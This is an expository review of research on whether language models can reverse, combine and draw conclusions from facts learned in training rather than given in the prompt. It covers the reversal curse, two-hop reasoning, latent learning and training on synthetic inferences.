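A model that can retrieve a fact may still be unable to do much with it. In part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used models that had been trained on five varied biographies of each person and could state almost anyone's birth date or major. They then trained these models to answer questions that require one further step, such as whether Anya was born in an even month. Other questions were about "luckiness" scores from 0 to 99, which they had assigned to each of 100 majors. As before, they tested the models on people who had not appeared in the training questions.

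Each model answered either directly or after writing down the stored fact, such as "October" before "yes". The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on questions about 50,000 people.

| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
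| What remainder does the subject's score leave when divided by 5? | 20.0 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
| Did this person study a luckier subject than that one? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| How much luckier is this person's subject than that one's? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

The results in the first row are less impressive than they look because the task only requires sorting twelve months into two groups. With questions about 10,000 people, the model still got only 76% right when it answered directly. When it had to compare subjects, its direct answers were barely better than guessing, even after 2.5 million training examples.

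A model could give Anya's full date of birth but often not the year alone. The biographies used the American format, which puts the year last, and the model apparently had to write the month and day before it could produce the year.

If a model doesn't write the fact down first, it has to find the fact and use it in a single forward pass. Training it to write the fact first did little to improve its direct answers. Even when half of the training examples included the written step, the model reached only 55% accuracy when comparing people's subjects directly. Extra training in stating people's birth dates and subjects didn't help much either.

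Until they wrote a fact out, the models had something close to Ryle's "museum-possession" of it.

These were small models trained on very narrow data, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the 2023 version of GPT-4. They asked it which of two celebrities was born earlier. It was right 71% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910, even though it could state the birth dates of the people in the test 99% of the time. In their examples, GPT-4 answered correctly once it had written out the dates. This test is less well controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which comparisons GPT-4 had already seen in training, but it suggests that the problem was not confined to small models.

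Models can sometimes draw conclusions from new facts quite easily. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that models do this by associating a fact with an implication, which they can learn to do from few examples, even when the two are unrelated. For example, a model that has read about several Norwegian suppliers that deliver late might expect the next Norwegian supplier to deliver late, for the same reason that it would expect that supplier to quote prices in kroner. On this view, a correct conclusion is weak evidence that the model has understood why it follows.

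### The same gap in newer models

GPT-3 and the small models trained on biographies are old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Few researchers have repeated the experiments in their original form. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) came closest in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on descriptions of Pangolin, of an Albatross that answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and of a new chatbot called Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with a vowel.

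They also reversed the task by putting a conversation in the prompt in which the assistant had already answered several questions in German, then asking the model for its name. GPT-4o often answered "Pangolin", although no German reply had appeared next to that name in its training. It mostly failed with the other two chatbots, and after Axolotl's vowel-heavy answers it gave the name "Axolotl" less often than before. So a much stronger model than GPT-3 still used some descriptions and not others. The comparison is imperfect because the descriptions go from name to habit, while this task goes from habit to name, which is often harder for models.

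In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained models on answers with more and more words beginning with a vowel. A GPT-4o model that had already been trained on text about Axolotl learned this pattern more strongly than one that had not. As in the earlier result with LLaMA and German, a description influenced what the model learned from later training.

The best evidence on the leading models of late 2025 concerns ordinary facts from Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and tried to distinguish wrong answers where the model never stored the fact from those where it stored the fact but could not retrieve it.

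They asked each question eight times and computed

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers to question q and i the number of incorrect ones. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If g(q) exceeded 0.5 on at least one of these two tasks, they counted the fact as stored. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to exceed 0.5 on all of four ordinary questions without the passage. Two of these asked about the fact in the same direction as Wikipedia and two in the opposite direction.

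By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without writing out their reasoning. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Greater size alone led a model to store more facts but did not necessarily make it better at recalling them.

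The definitions probably exaggerate the gap. A model needs only one success to count as having stored a fact but four to count as knowing it. If it passed each of the four questions for 93% of the facts, and its failures were independent, it would pass all four for only about 75%. Half of the questions also ask about the fact in reverse, which is a known weakness of language models. The results for obscure facts are harder to explain this way, because the same definitions applied to obscure and popular facts. The leading models had stored obscure facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the difference in recall was often more than 25 points.

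Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall depends on how closely a question resembles the conditions under which the model learned the fact. This fits the experiments with biographies. Many people have written about a popular subject in many ways, while an obscure one may appear in only a few similar texts. But the researchers could not see the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, so they could not directly test how variety in the texts affects recall.

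Their benchmark also tests only whether a model can answer questions, which is the first half of what Berglund and colleagues tested with GPT-3. A question about a band's first concert identifies what to look for, and a model that reasons before it answers can keep searching for it. An invoice for 730 gives the firm's model no such hint about signatures.

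## Reversing and combining facts stored in the weights

A model can fail to answer a question that names exactly the right subject if it must first reverse the stored fact or combine it with a second one. Both are basic steps. Someone who knows that Russ is married to Hay also knows that Hay is married to Russ. If she then hears that Hay was born in a town called Showing, she can say where Russ's spouse was born. Language models often fail at both steps when they hold the facts only in their weights.

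### Facts that run in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on one-sentence facts about invented celebrities. In one group of 30 facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In a second group, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order as the original. The facts in a third group appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts hold both ways.

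When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 50.0% of names. The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When the question reversed the order, accuracy fell to 0.1% in one group and zero in the other.

A model can answer wrongly and still have partial knowledge, so the researchers also compared the probability it gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the training data. They trained four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and the correct name was not significantly more likely in any of the 12 runs. As far as the researchers could measure, training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" had taught the model nothing about who the director was, although models easily reverse such a sentence when it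 is in the prompt.

GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. With ten attempts at each question, it could name a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but could name the famous child from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4's training data are secret and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

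In the experiment that matters most for rules, the researchers trained Llama models on instructions instead of facts. There were 1,100 instructions for answering particular questions, such as what the model's favourite book was as a child. The instructions put the question before the answer in one version of the data and after it in the other ("Answer with … when you see …"). For 1,000 of the instructions, the training data also included an example of the question with its answer. On the other 100, the models gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time if the instruction had put the question first, but less than 7% of the time if it had put the answer first, which is probably no better than guessing.

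If this carries over to the hypothetical firm, "Invoices above 500 need two signatures" is a safer sentence to train on than "Get two signatures on every invoice above 500", because it mentions the invoice before the signatures. That matches the order in use, where the model is given an invoice and then has to determine whether it needs two signatures.

### A table with one row per token

A very small model is enough to produce the effect. Suppose it knows four tokens, A, B, C and D, and predicts the next token from the current one alone. It keeps a table of scores with one row for each current token, where s(x, y) is the score for y after x, and it turns the scores into probabilities with

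P(y | x) = exp s(x, y) / Σ_z exp s(x, z)

All 16 scores start at zero, so every probability is 0.25. We now train the model on the text "A then B", which means reducing L = −log P(B | A). Only row A enters this quantity. Its slopes are

∂L/∂s(A, B) = P(B | A) − 1

∂L/∂s(A, y) = P(y | A) for y = A, C or D

∂L/∂s(B, y) = 0 for every y

A training step moves each score against its slope. With a step size of 1, the first step raises s(A, B) by 0.75 and lowers the other three scores in row A by 0.25, which takes P(B | A) from 0.25 to 0.48. After eight steps it is 0.90, and the table looks like this:

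| | A next | B next | C next | D next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A, scores | −0.83 | 2.48 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Row A, probabilities | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Row B, scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row B, probabilities | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

P(A | B) is still 0.25 and would stay there after a million more steps. Also training on "C then D" and "D then C" would not help, because those texts change only rows C and D. This matches the finding that the third group of celebrities did not help with the other two.

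Real language models don't work like this table. Almost all of them are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and use the same weights for all tokens. Training on "A then B" can therefore change what the model predicts after B. A slightly better toy captures this by computing the score as s(x, y) = xᵀΘy, where x and y are now the tokens' vectors and Θ is a single table of weights that all pairs share. One training step on "A then B" with step size η adds η·a(b − m)ᵀ to Θ, where m is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The score for A after B then changes by

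Δs(B, A) = η (b·a) [(b − m)·a]

If the vectors for A and B are at right angles, b·a is zero and the reversed score doesn't change. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles, so the change is tiny. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) analyses this kind of training mathematically, on data that include both directions of every pair except one. The proofs represent the influence of one pair on another with a small factor ε. When ε is small enough, the model learns almost nothing about the missing direction from the pairs that appear in both directions.

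The improved toy still has no layers or pretraining, and its facts consist of single tokens. The lack of pretraining matters because people often state the same fact in both orders, so a model could learn from ordinary text that "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely. Berglund and colleagues allow that a model might in principle learn to store facts symmetrically, but theirs evidently had not. Consistent with the toy, they tentatively suggest that the update is "myopic", meaning that it improves the prediction of B from A regardless of whether the model will later have to predict A from B.

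If that is right, the remedy is to train the model to predict in both directions, and this seems to work. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks instead of only continuing text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama zero. Fine-tuning Llama with a similar two-way objective raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept the ordinary objective but trained on each text twice, forwards and then backwards, leaving names and other chosen phrases intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained only on forward text with the same amount of computation.

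Golovneva and colleagues also explain that more text does not solve the problem, because word frequencies are so uneven that most names are rare even in trillions of tokens. A rare fact may never appear in both orders. But someone who writes training documents about a chosen fact can state it both ways.

### Two lookups in one pass

To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", the model must get from Russ to Hay and then from Hay to Showing. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Hay is the bridge entity that links the two facts. The lookup table cannot answer it, because given Russ it returns only Hay, and it would use the row for Hay only if Hay became the input.

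A transformer has dozens of layers, so a later layer could in principle use what an earlier one has found. But each forward pass goes through the layers once, in a fixed order, so the model has to find the linking entity before it reaches a layer that can retrieve the second fact. The model can answer if the tenth layer finds Hay and the twentieth can retrieve Hay's birthplace, Showing, but not if the twentieth layer finds Hay and only the tenth holds the birthplace. Writing out "Russ is married to Hay" first removes this constraint, because "Hay" then goes through every layer again as input.

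Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models could do this with new facts. They invented 693 chains like the one about Russ, with 30 wordings of every question. For 450 of the chains, the training data included both the single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, in separate documents. The four models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the single facts and could usually answer the held-out two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. All four were at chance when they had to answer directly. For the two models where the researchers could check, the correct city was no more probable than a city from another question.

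Layer order alone cannot explain a result that bad. If training put facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by updating only layers 0 to 12 of Llama when training on the first facts, and only layers 12 to 24 when training on the second facts. The accuracy of direct answers stayed close to chance. They then added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its tenth layer. The model learned to do so for the questions it was trained on but not for new ones.

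Their explanation, which the paper presents as a conjecture, resembles the reversal curse. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. Directly answering where Russ's spouse was born requires one internal representation to serve as both output and input, but nothing in training made the two versions match.

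Two changes to the experiment made direct answers possible. In the first, the researchers put both facts about a chain in the same training document, in logical order, and Llama's accuracy rose above chance. The model may have learned the link between "Russ" and "Showing" directly, rather than combining two stored facts, because "Showing" now came after "Russ" in the text. Even so, if the firm's handbook says on one page that invoices above 500 are class B payments, and on another that class B payments need two signatures, putting both sentences on the same page would make it better training material.

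The second change is more informative. The researchers trained Llama on an invented first fact, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on pretraining for the second, that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of two-hop questions directly. This is close to a third of the most it could have scored, since it recalled the second fact only about 65% of the time. No text linked Nadia to Odersky, so the model must have combined the facts in the forward pass.

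### What pretraining supplies

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, also paired a new fact with one the model already knew, and looked inside the model to see how it combined them. They distinguish three groups of components. Informative components store the new fact through changes to their weights. Upstream components come earlier and turn the prompt into a suitable query for that fact. Downstream components process what the informative components return. If a model has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and someone asks what language people speak in his city, the upstream components identify John Doe, the informative components supply Tokyo, and the downstream components get from Tokyo to Japanese.

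The new fact can also be the second step. After training on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", a model might have to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. Feng and colleagues predicted that a model needs the fact stored in different layers depending on whether it is the first or second step. They tested this on OLMo-7b, an earlier relative of the Olmo 3 models, by freezing some of its 32 layers during fine-tuning. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer among the candidates, where 0 means the model always put it first.

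| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | Recall of the new fact | New fact as first step | New fact as second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no training) | 9.1–9.2 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

With the first 24 layers frozen, the model can store John Doe's city only in its last layers. It recalls the city perfectly, but too few layers remain to look up the language. With the last eight frozen, the fact about the mayor is stored in layers that have already run by the time the model connects the temple to Tokyo. A recall test would not distinguish the three trained models in the table. The finding also matters for direct edits to the weights, which often target a few layers. Feng and colleagues conclude that such edits should change the fact throughout the network.

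They propose that models acquire the upstream and downstream parts during pretraining, when a text states a consequence of something the model already knows. The model can memorise the consequence as a separate fact, or it can learn to derive it from what it has stored, which gives it something it can reuse. If this is right, order should matter, because a model that sees every consequence before the corresponding fact has nothing yet to derive the consequences from.

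To check, they invented the relations "dax" and "wug" and assigned an animal to each city, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that saw the facts first, or facts and consequences mixed together, could later derive the consequences of new dax facts. Models that saw the consequences first did much worse, although they had learned the same sentences equally well. Similar effects appeared in versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

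The researchers also took the weight change from training on the consequences and added it to a copy of OLMo-7b that had learned different dax facts. The average rank of the correct consequences of those facts improved from 9.1 to 1.1, so the change contained a procedure for getting from city to animal. It also contained some of the specific pairings of people and animals, because the consequences of the original facts became more likely too.

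Balesni and colleagues' models could combine two facts when the entity linking them was something like Tokyo or Scala, which pretraining texts mention in many contexts. They failed when it was Hay, an invented person who appeared only in the fine-tuning data. A lack of the necessary machinery for invented people may not explain the failure, because the models had also seen 450 chains in which the answer followed from two facts, mixed in with the facts themselves. By Feng and colleagues' account, those examples should have taught the models at least some of that machinery. Balesni and colleagues call the contrast surprising and leave it unexplained. Layer order seems to be necessary for a direct answer but not sufficient.

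### Direct answers from newer models

Models have since become much better at combining facts from pretraining. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and it is unlikely to have read the answer anywhere. He chose the questions so that always giving the most likely answer would score below 5%.

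GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7% right, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. In one three-hop question, Gemini correctly named the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches Pushkin's age at death. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

Greenblatt obtained the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini by adding filler, a count from 1 to 300, after each question before the model had to answer. Without the filler, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute but doesn't add layers, so it may make each lookup more reliable without permitting a longer chain. The Gemini scores are also less certain because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning.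 Greenblatt had to use a workaround, and he cannot rule out that Gemini sometimes used hidden reasoning.

Models found adding separately stored numbers easier than chaining facts. In 2023 Leo Gao predicted that by 2026 models would still be unable to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death without written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the sum right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of sums they scored about 86% and 89%. The near-total failure of Allen-Zhu and Li's small models to compare two stored attributes was therefore not a permanent limit on language models.

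### Whether injected facts benefit

Greenblatt's questions use facts from the models' pretraining data, where they usually appeared many times and in many contexts. He notes that models seem to succeed much less often with facts learned in fine-tuning. Those are the relevant facts for a developer who injects a new rule.

The most recent direct evidence comes from Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They taught six Qwen and Llama models of 1 billion to 8 billion weights facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models already knew at most 6% of these facts. A typical pair of facts was that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets it. After training, the models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required chaining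 two of them, and the gap remained in the larger models.

The models did much better, at 77% to 98%, when they had to name the one thing that two facts had in common. But this shared item was already the memorised answer to each fact on its own, so a model could succeed by repeating it.

Dai and colleagues then intervened in the failed cases. They copied the numbers representing the question's subject from one layer into another layer of the same model and let the computation continue. For the largest Qwen model, this raised accuracy on chained biomedical questions from 12% to 50%. Copying from an unrelated fact raised it only to 19%. The 50% is an upper bound, since the researchers used the correct answers to select the most effective layers. Still, the copying adds no new information, so in many of the failed cases the model must have contained the necessary information without using it.

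Layer order alone does not explain all the successful copies. Some went from late layers back to middle ones, which fits the idea that the model had found the bridge too late. Others went from early layers forward to middle ones, so the information was available in time, but the middle layers did not receive it in a form they could use. That is closer to Balesni and colleagues' idea of a mismatch between representations. Dai and colleagues also added a training objective that makes the middle layer's representation of the subject more like the deeper layer's. It nearly doubled the accuracy of two Qwen models on chained questions and improved that of two Llama models by about a fifth, from low starting points in every case.

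A fact's usefulness may also depend on how the model represented the relevant knowledge before fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, from which a model draws further conclusions, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. The conclusions are statistical guesses, not strict deductions. How well a linear probe could read out the relevant knowledge before fine-tuning predicted generalisation better than recall did, even after the researchers controlled for how often the subject occurs.

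None of these studies injects two new facts into a model as capable as Gemini 3 Pro, so the strongest models might combine new facts well too, but there is little evidence that they do. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the larger models in each family were somewhat better at chaining biomedical facts, but the best still answered only 18% of the questions, and the largest model tested had 8 billion weights. The gains Greenblatt measured could just as easily come from richer pretraining on familiar facts as from a better general ability to combine facts. The evidence does support a middle case, in which a model combines a new fact with ones it already knew. For example, a model that learns that a supplier is based in Oslo has a fair chance of using what it already knows about Norway.

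### What writing out the steps restores

Writing out the reasoning removes the constraint of layer order. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy from chance to a good level on facts the models had learned separately, but their training had included writing such steps. Dai and colleagues only asked their Qwen models to reason step by step, and accuracy on chained biomedical questions rose from 8–12% to 13–39%. The same instruction cut accuracy by roughly half or more on questions about what two facts have in common. Small models evidently do not always pick the right stored fact to write down.

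In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) show a case where writing out steps does not enable a model to combine facts stored in its weights. They trained the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on the birth years of invented characters with names like ReverentDawn. In one task, the model had to say whether two characters were born in the same year. In another, it had to work out a character's birth year after being told that he shared it with someone whose birth year it had learned. The model scored 100% on both tasks when the facts were in the prompt. When the facts were in its weights, it scored 51% on the first task and 5% on the second, about the same as guessing (50% and 5%).

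Putting the two facts side by side in the training text barely helped, unlike in Balesni and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because Hu and colleagues' tasks required a comparison or a reversal, so the model could not rely on a direct link from the character to the answer. Training on ten thousand examples of the inference itself, without written steps, helped only slightly.

Hu and colleagues then trained the model to write down the relevant facts before answering. Accuracy rose to 93.5% on the first task but reached only 7.5% on the second. In the second task, the model first had to name the other character with the same birth year, and it never named the right one. The training facts had listed that other character first, so the model had to recall the fact in reverse, and Hu and colleagues relate the failure to the reversal curse.

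Writing "Hay" helps with a chain of lookups because the name becomes an input for the next one. It doesn't help when the model has learned a fact only in the opposite direction. A model that reasons at length could still propose candidates and check each one in the direction it learned. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, for example, it could name each candidate's mother until it reached Tom Cruise. This works only if the right candidate comes up, which is more likely for a film star than for ReverentDawn.

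## Facts in the prompt compared with facts in the weights

Hu and colleagues' Llama model compared birth years perfectly when the years were in its prompt, but did no better than guessing when it had learned the same years in training. To measure this contrast properly, researchers have to use the same model, information and questions in both conditions.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that early comparisons often fine-tuned a model of one size and prompted a model of another. When they held the model and the number of examples constant, the two methods generalised about equally well to difficult test sets. But their models were learning to do a task from a few examples. Whether a fact is in the prompt or in the weights may matter much more when a model has to draw a conclusion from it.

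### The same facts in two places

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts in two ways. In one condition, they put documents containing the facts in the prompt with the question (in-context learning). In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the same documents and then asked the question alone.

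They used made-up words and people so that pretraining would not help. Their richest dataset kept the real-world structure of 110 categories of animals and objects, which inherit properties from broader categories, but replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". The researchers spread the facts over 2,200 short Wikipedia-style articles. They scored the model by which of several answers it gave the highest probability. A wrong answer such as "gruds are zept" used a property that belonged to another category, so it looked as familiar as the right one.

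| Test | Example | Documents in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing facts about invented celebrities | From "Daphne Barrington is the director of …" to the director's name | Almost always right | Almost always wrong |
| Reversing nonsense comparisons | From "femp are more dangerous than glon" to "glon are less dangerous than femp" | Better than fine-tuning, by a smaller margin | Worse than the prompt |
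| Syllogisms | From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" to "All troff are yomp" | Much better than fine-tuning | Better than guessing |
| Reversals within the hierarchy | From "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds" | Clearly better than fine-tuning | Better than guessing |
| Categories with one stated fact | From a category's parent to everything that follows from it | Barely better than fine-tuning | Poor |

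The near-zero score in the first row overstates how much fine-tuning failed to teach. Guessing among the four names would have been right 25% of the time. The model did worse because it always preferred names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question was.

Fine-tuning did generalise in some tests. A model that has learned "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" just because the words are associated. That shortcut works for some syllogisms but gives the wrong answer for most. Related facts probably helped with reversals within the hierarchy. If the training text says that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the model can use the wings as further evidence that eagles are birds, whereas an isolated fact about a celebrity has no related facts to support its reversal.

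Putting the documents in the prompt had weaknesses too. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model did much worse with the documents in its prompt, perhaps because it makes poor use of a long prompt full of words it has no associations with. A smaller version of Gemini did better on some tests, including syllogisms, after fine-tuning than with the documents in the prompt. The advantage of using the prompt therefore depends on the model's ability to use a long prompt.

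In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues also taught the model a procedure from examples. They invented "derivatoids", which resemble derivatives in calculus but follow unusual rules, such as turning bˣ into xᵇ. With only a few worked examples, the model did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples to the prompt barely changed its performance, while fine-tuning on more examples steadily improved it.

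### Before and after the question

The order of events is probably a large part of the explanation. Let x be a text, t a question about it, y an answer and θ the model's weights. With the text in the prompt, the model computes

p(y | x, t; θ)

so it has the text and the question together. With the text in training, there are two separate steps:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(x; θ), and later p(y | t; θ′)

The first step changes the weights, with step size η, to make the text more predictable, without using the question. When someone later asks the question, the text is no longer in the prompt and only its effect on the weights remains.

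Attention is what lets the model use the text and the question together. Each token i in the prompt supplies a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both of them vectors, and the token that the model is currently processing supplies a query q. Leaving out a scaling factor, the model gives token i the weight

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

and adds Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ to its computation. Suppose the prompt says that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" and makes similar statements about two other people and their films. For simplicity, let one token stand for each title. Daphne's name comes before her title, so earlier layers can already have copied the name into the title's value. A question about who directed "A Journey Through Time" then produces a query that matches this title's key, with a score of 4, say, against 0 for the other two. The three weights come to 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and Daphne's name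 reaches the answer even though the sentence was written in the opposite direction. Another question would produce another query and draw something else from the same sentences.

### Latent learning

In *Latent learning*, the same group (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general account of the difference. They argue that language models mostly fail at what psychologists call latent learning when they learn through their weights. Latent learning means learning something that is no use for the task at hand but may be useful for another. For example, work following Hugh Blodgett's 1929 maze experiments found that rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored any food and water they came across, but hurried to the right places when they were later hungry or thirsty.

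Their simplest illustration is a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" and the question "Who did Plato teach?". They predict four results:

| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence seen only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

The three successes rule out the obvious explanations for the failure. The model has stored the fact, because it can answer the first question without the sentence in the prompt. It can also reverse a fact, because it answers the second question when the sentence is in the prompt.

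The researchers tested the prediction by training small models from scratch on invented codebooks. Each codebook assigned an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training texts defined a codebook, some used one to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, a few symbols appeared in the definitions but never in the encoding exercises. The trained models could recite those definitions and encode new messages that used the other symbols. They could also encode the omitted symbols if the definition was in the prompt, but almost always failed without it.

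This resembles the problem with the signature rule. The model could state every pair in the codebook and was well practised at encoding, but it could not use a pair it had seen only in a definition. In a second test, the researchers trained a model on 20,000 facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them. The model almost never got the 200 missing reversals right.

People and animals can also recall particular experiences, which psychologists call episodic memory. Lampinen and colleagues imitated this by retrieving the relevant training document and placing it in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. The models then did very well on both tests, but only if they had first learned how to use such documents. When the ordinary training data included no texts that showed a fact and its use together, the models with retrieval scored only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks.

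The effect also appeared outside text. The researchers trained agents to find 15 of the 20 objects in a maze, then sent them to the other five, which had never been goals. The agents had passed these objects many times. Agents that could use records of earlier episodes did significantly better than those that could not, but they still did much worse on the new goals than on the old ones.

The researchers chose the relevant document themselves, so these experiments don't test what may be the hardest part, which is finding it. A firm could keep its handbook in a database and add the right page to each prompt, but the search would have to find the signature rule from an invoice for 730 that doesn't mention signatures.

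The theory also has trouble explaining some of the models' successes. Berglund and colleagues' models sometimes answered in German when the prompt named only the company that made Pangolin, which looks like latent learning. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the company's name may lead to German through a chain of associations. Some independent evidence supports this, since models did worse at drawing conclusions when Lampinen and colleagues removed associative clues from a version of the nonsense hierarchy. But the theory does not yet specify how strong an association must be before a model can use a fact without the text in its prompt, so it is hard to predict which facts will prove useful.

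### Training on the model's own inferences

If a model draws better conclusions from text in its prompt, developers can have it write those conclusions down and then train it on them. In their controlled study, Lampinen and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They gave a model one training sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals that followed from it.
2. They put all the training documents in a prompt, picked out one, and asked for every consequence the model could derive by linking it with the rest.
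3. They added the results to the original documents and fine-tuned the model on both.

The instructions for the first step included an example in which the model is given "trillips are taller than zax" and should infer that "zax are shorter than trillips". Once the second sentence is in the training data, a question that begins with zax no longer requires the model to reverse the fact. In the second step, the model can combine facts from different articles. If one says that gruds are abmes and another says that abmes are rony, the model can write that gruds are rony.

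On the celebrity test, this raised the fine-tuned model from almost always wrong to about as good as a model with the documents in its prompt. On the nonsense hierarchy, the fine-tuned model often did better than the prompted one. The prompted model was at some disadvantage there, because the researchers included only one in eight documents in their largest prompts to keep the model from confusing the documents with each other.

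The extra sentences contain no new information about gruds. The researchers compare this to learning by thinking, in which a person works out what follows from what she already knows and can then use it more easily. The method requires more computation before training.

### From nonsense words to real documents

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, applied the same idea to larger and more realistic texts, starting with 1.3 million tokens of documents from a reading comprehension test. Simply rephrasing the documents repeatedly soon stopped helping. Their method, EntiGraph, instead picks out the people, places and other entities in a document and has a language model write about the connections between them. Using GPT-4, they expanded the documents to 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount.

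After training on this text, a model's accuracy improved 80% as much as it would have with the documents available during the test. If it scored 40% without the documents and 60% with them, for example, it would score 56% after training. Most of the documents' benefit had moved into the weights, but only after GPT-4 had written hundreds of times as much text as the documents contained.

With EntiGraph, the researchers decide what kind of text to write, whereas in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model come up with its own ways to study the material. A model with 8 billion weights then answered 66% of a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia, and 26% of the questions in FinanceBench, which covers companies' financial documents. They report relative gains of 313% and 160% over ordinary fine-tuning, which implies that ordinary fine-tuning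 scored only about 16% and 10%. The FinanceBench score is still poor, and both tests mostly show that a model can recall what it has read.

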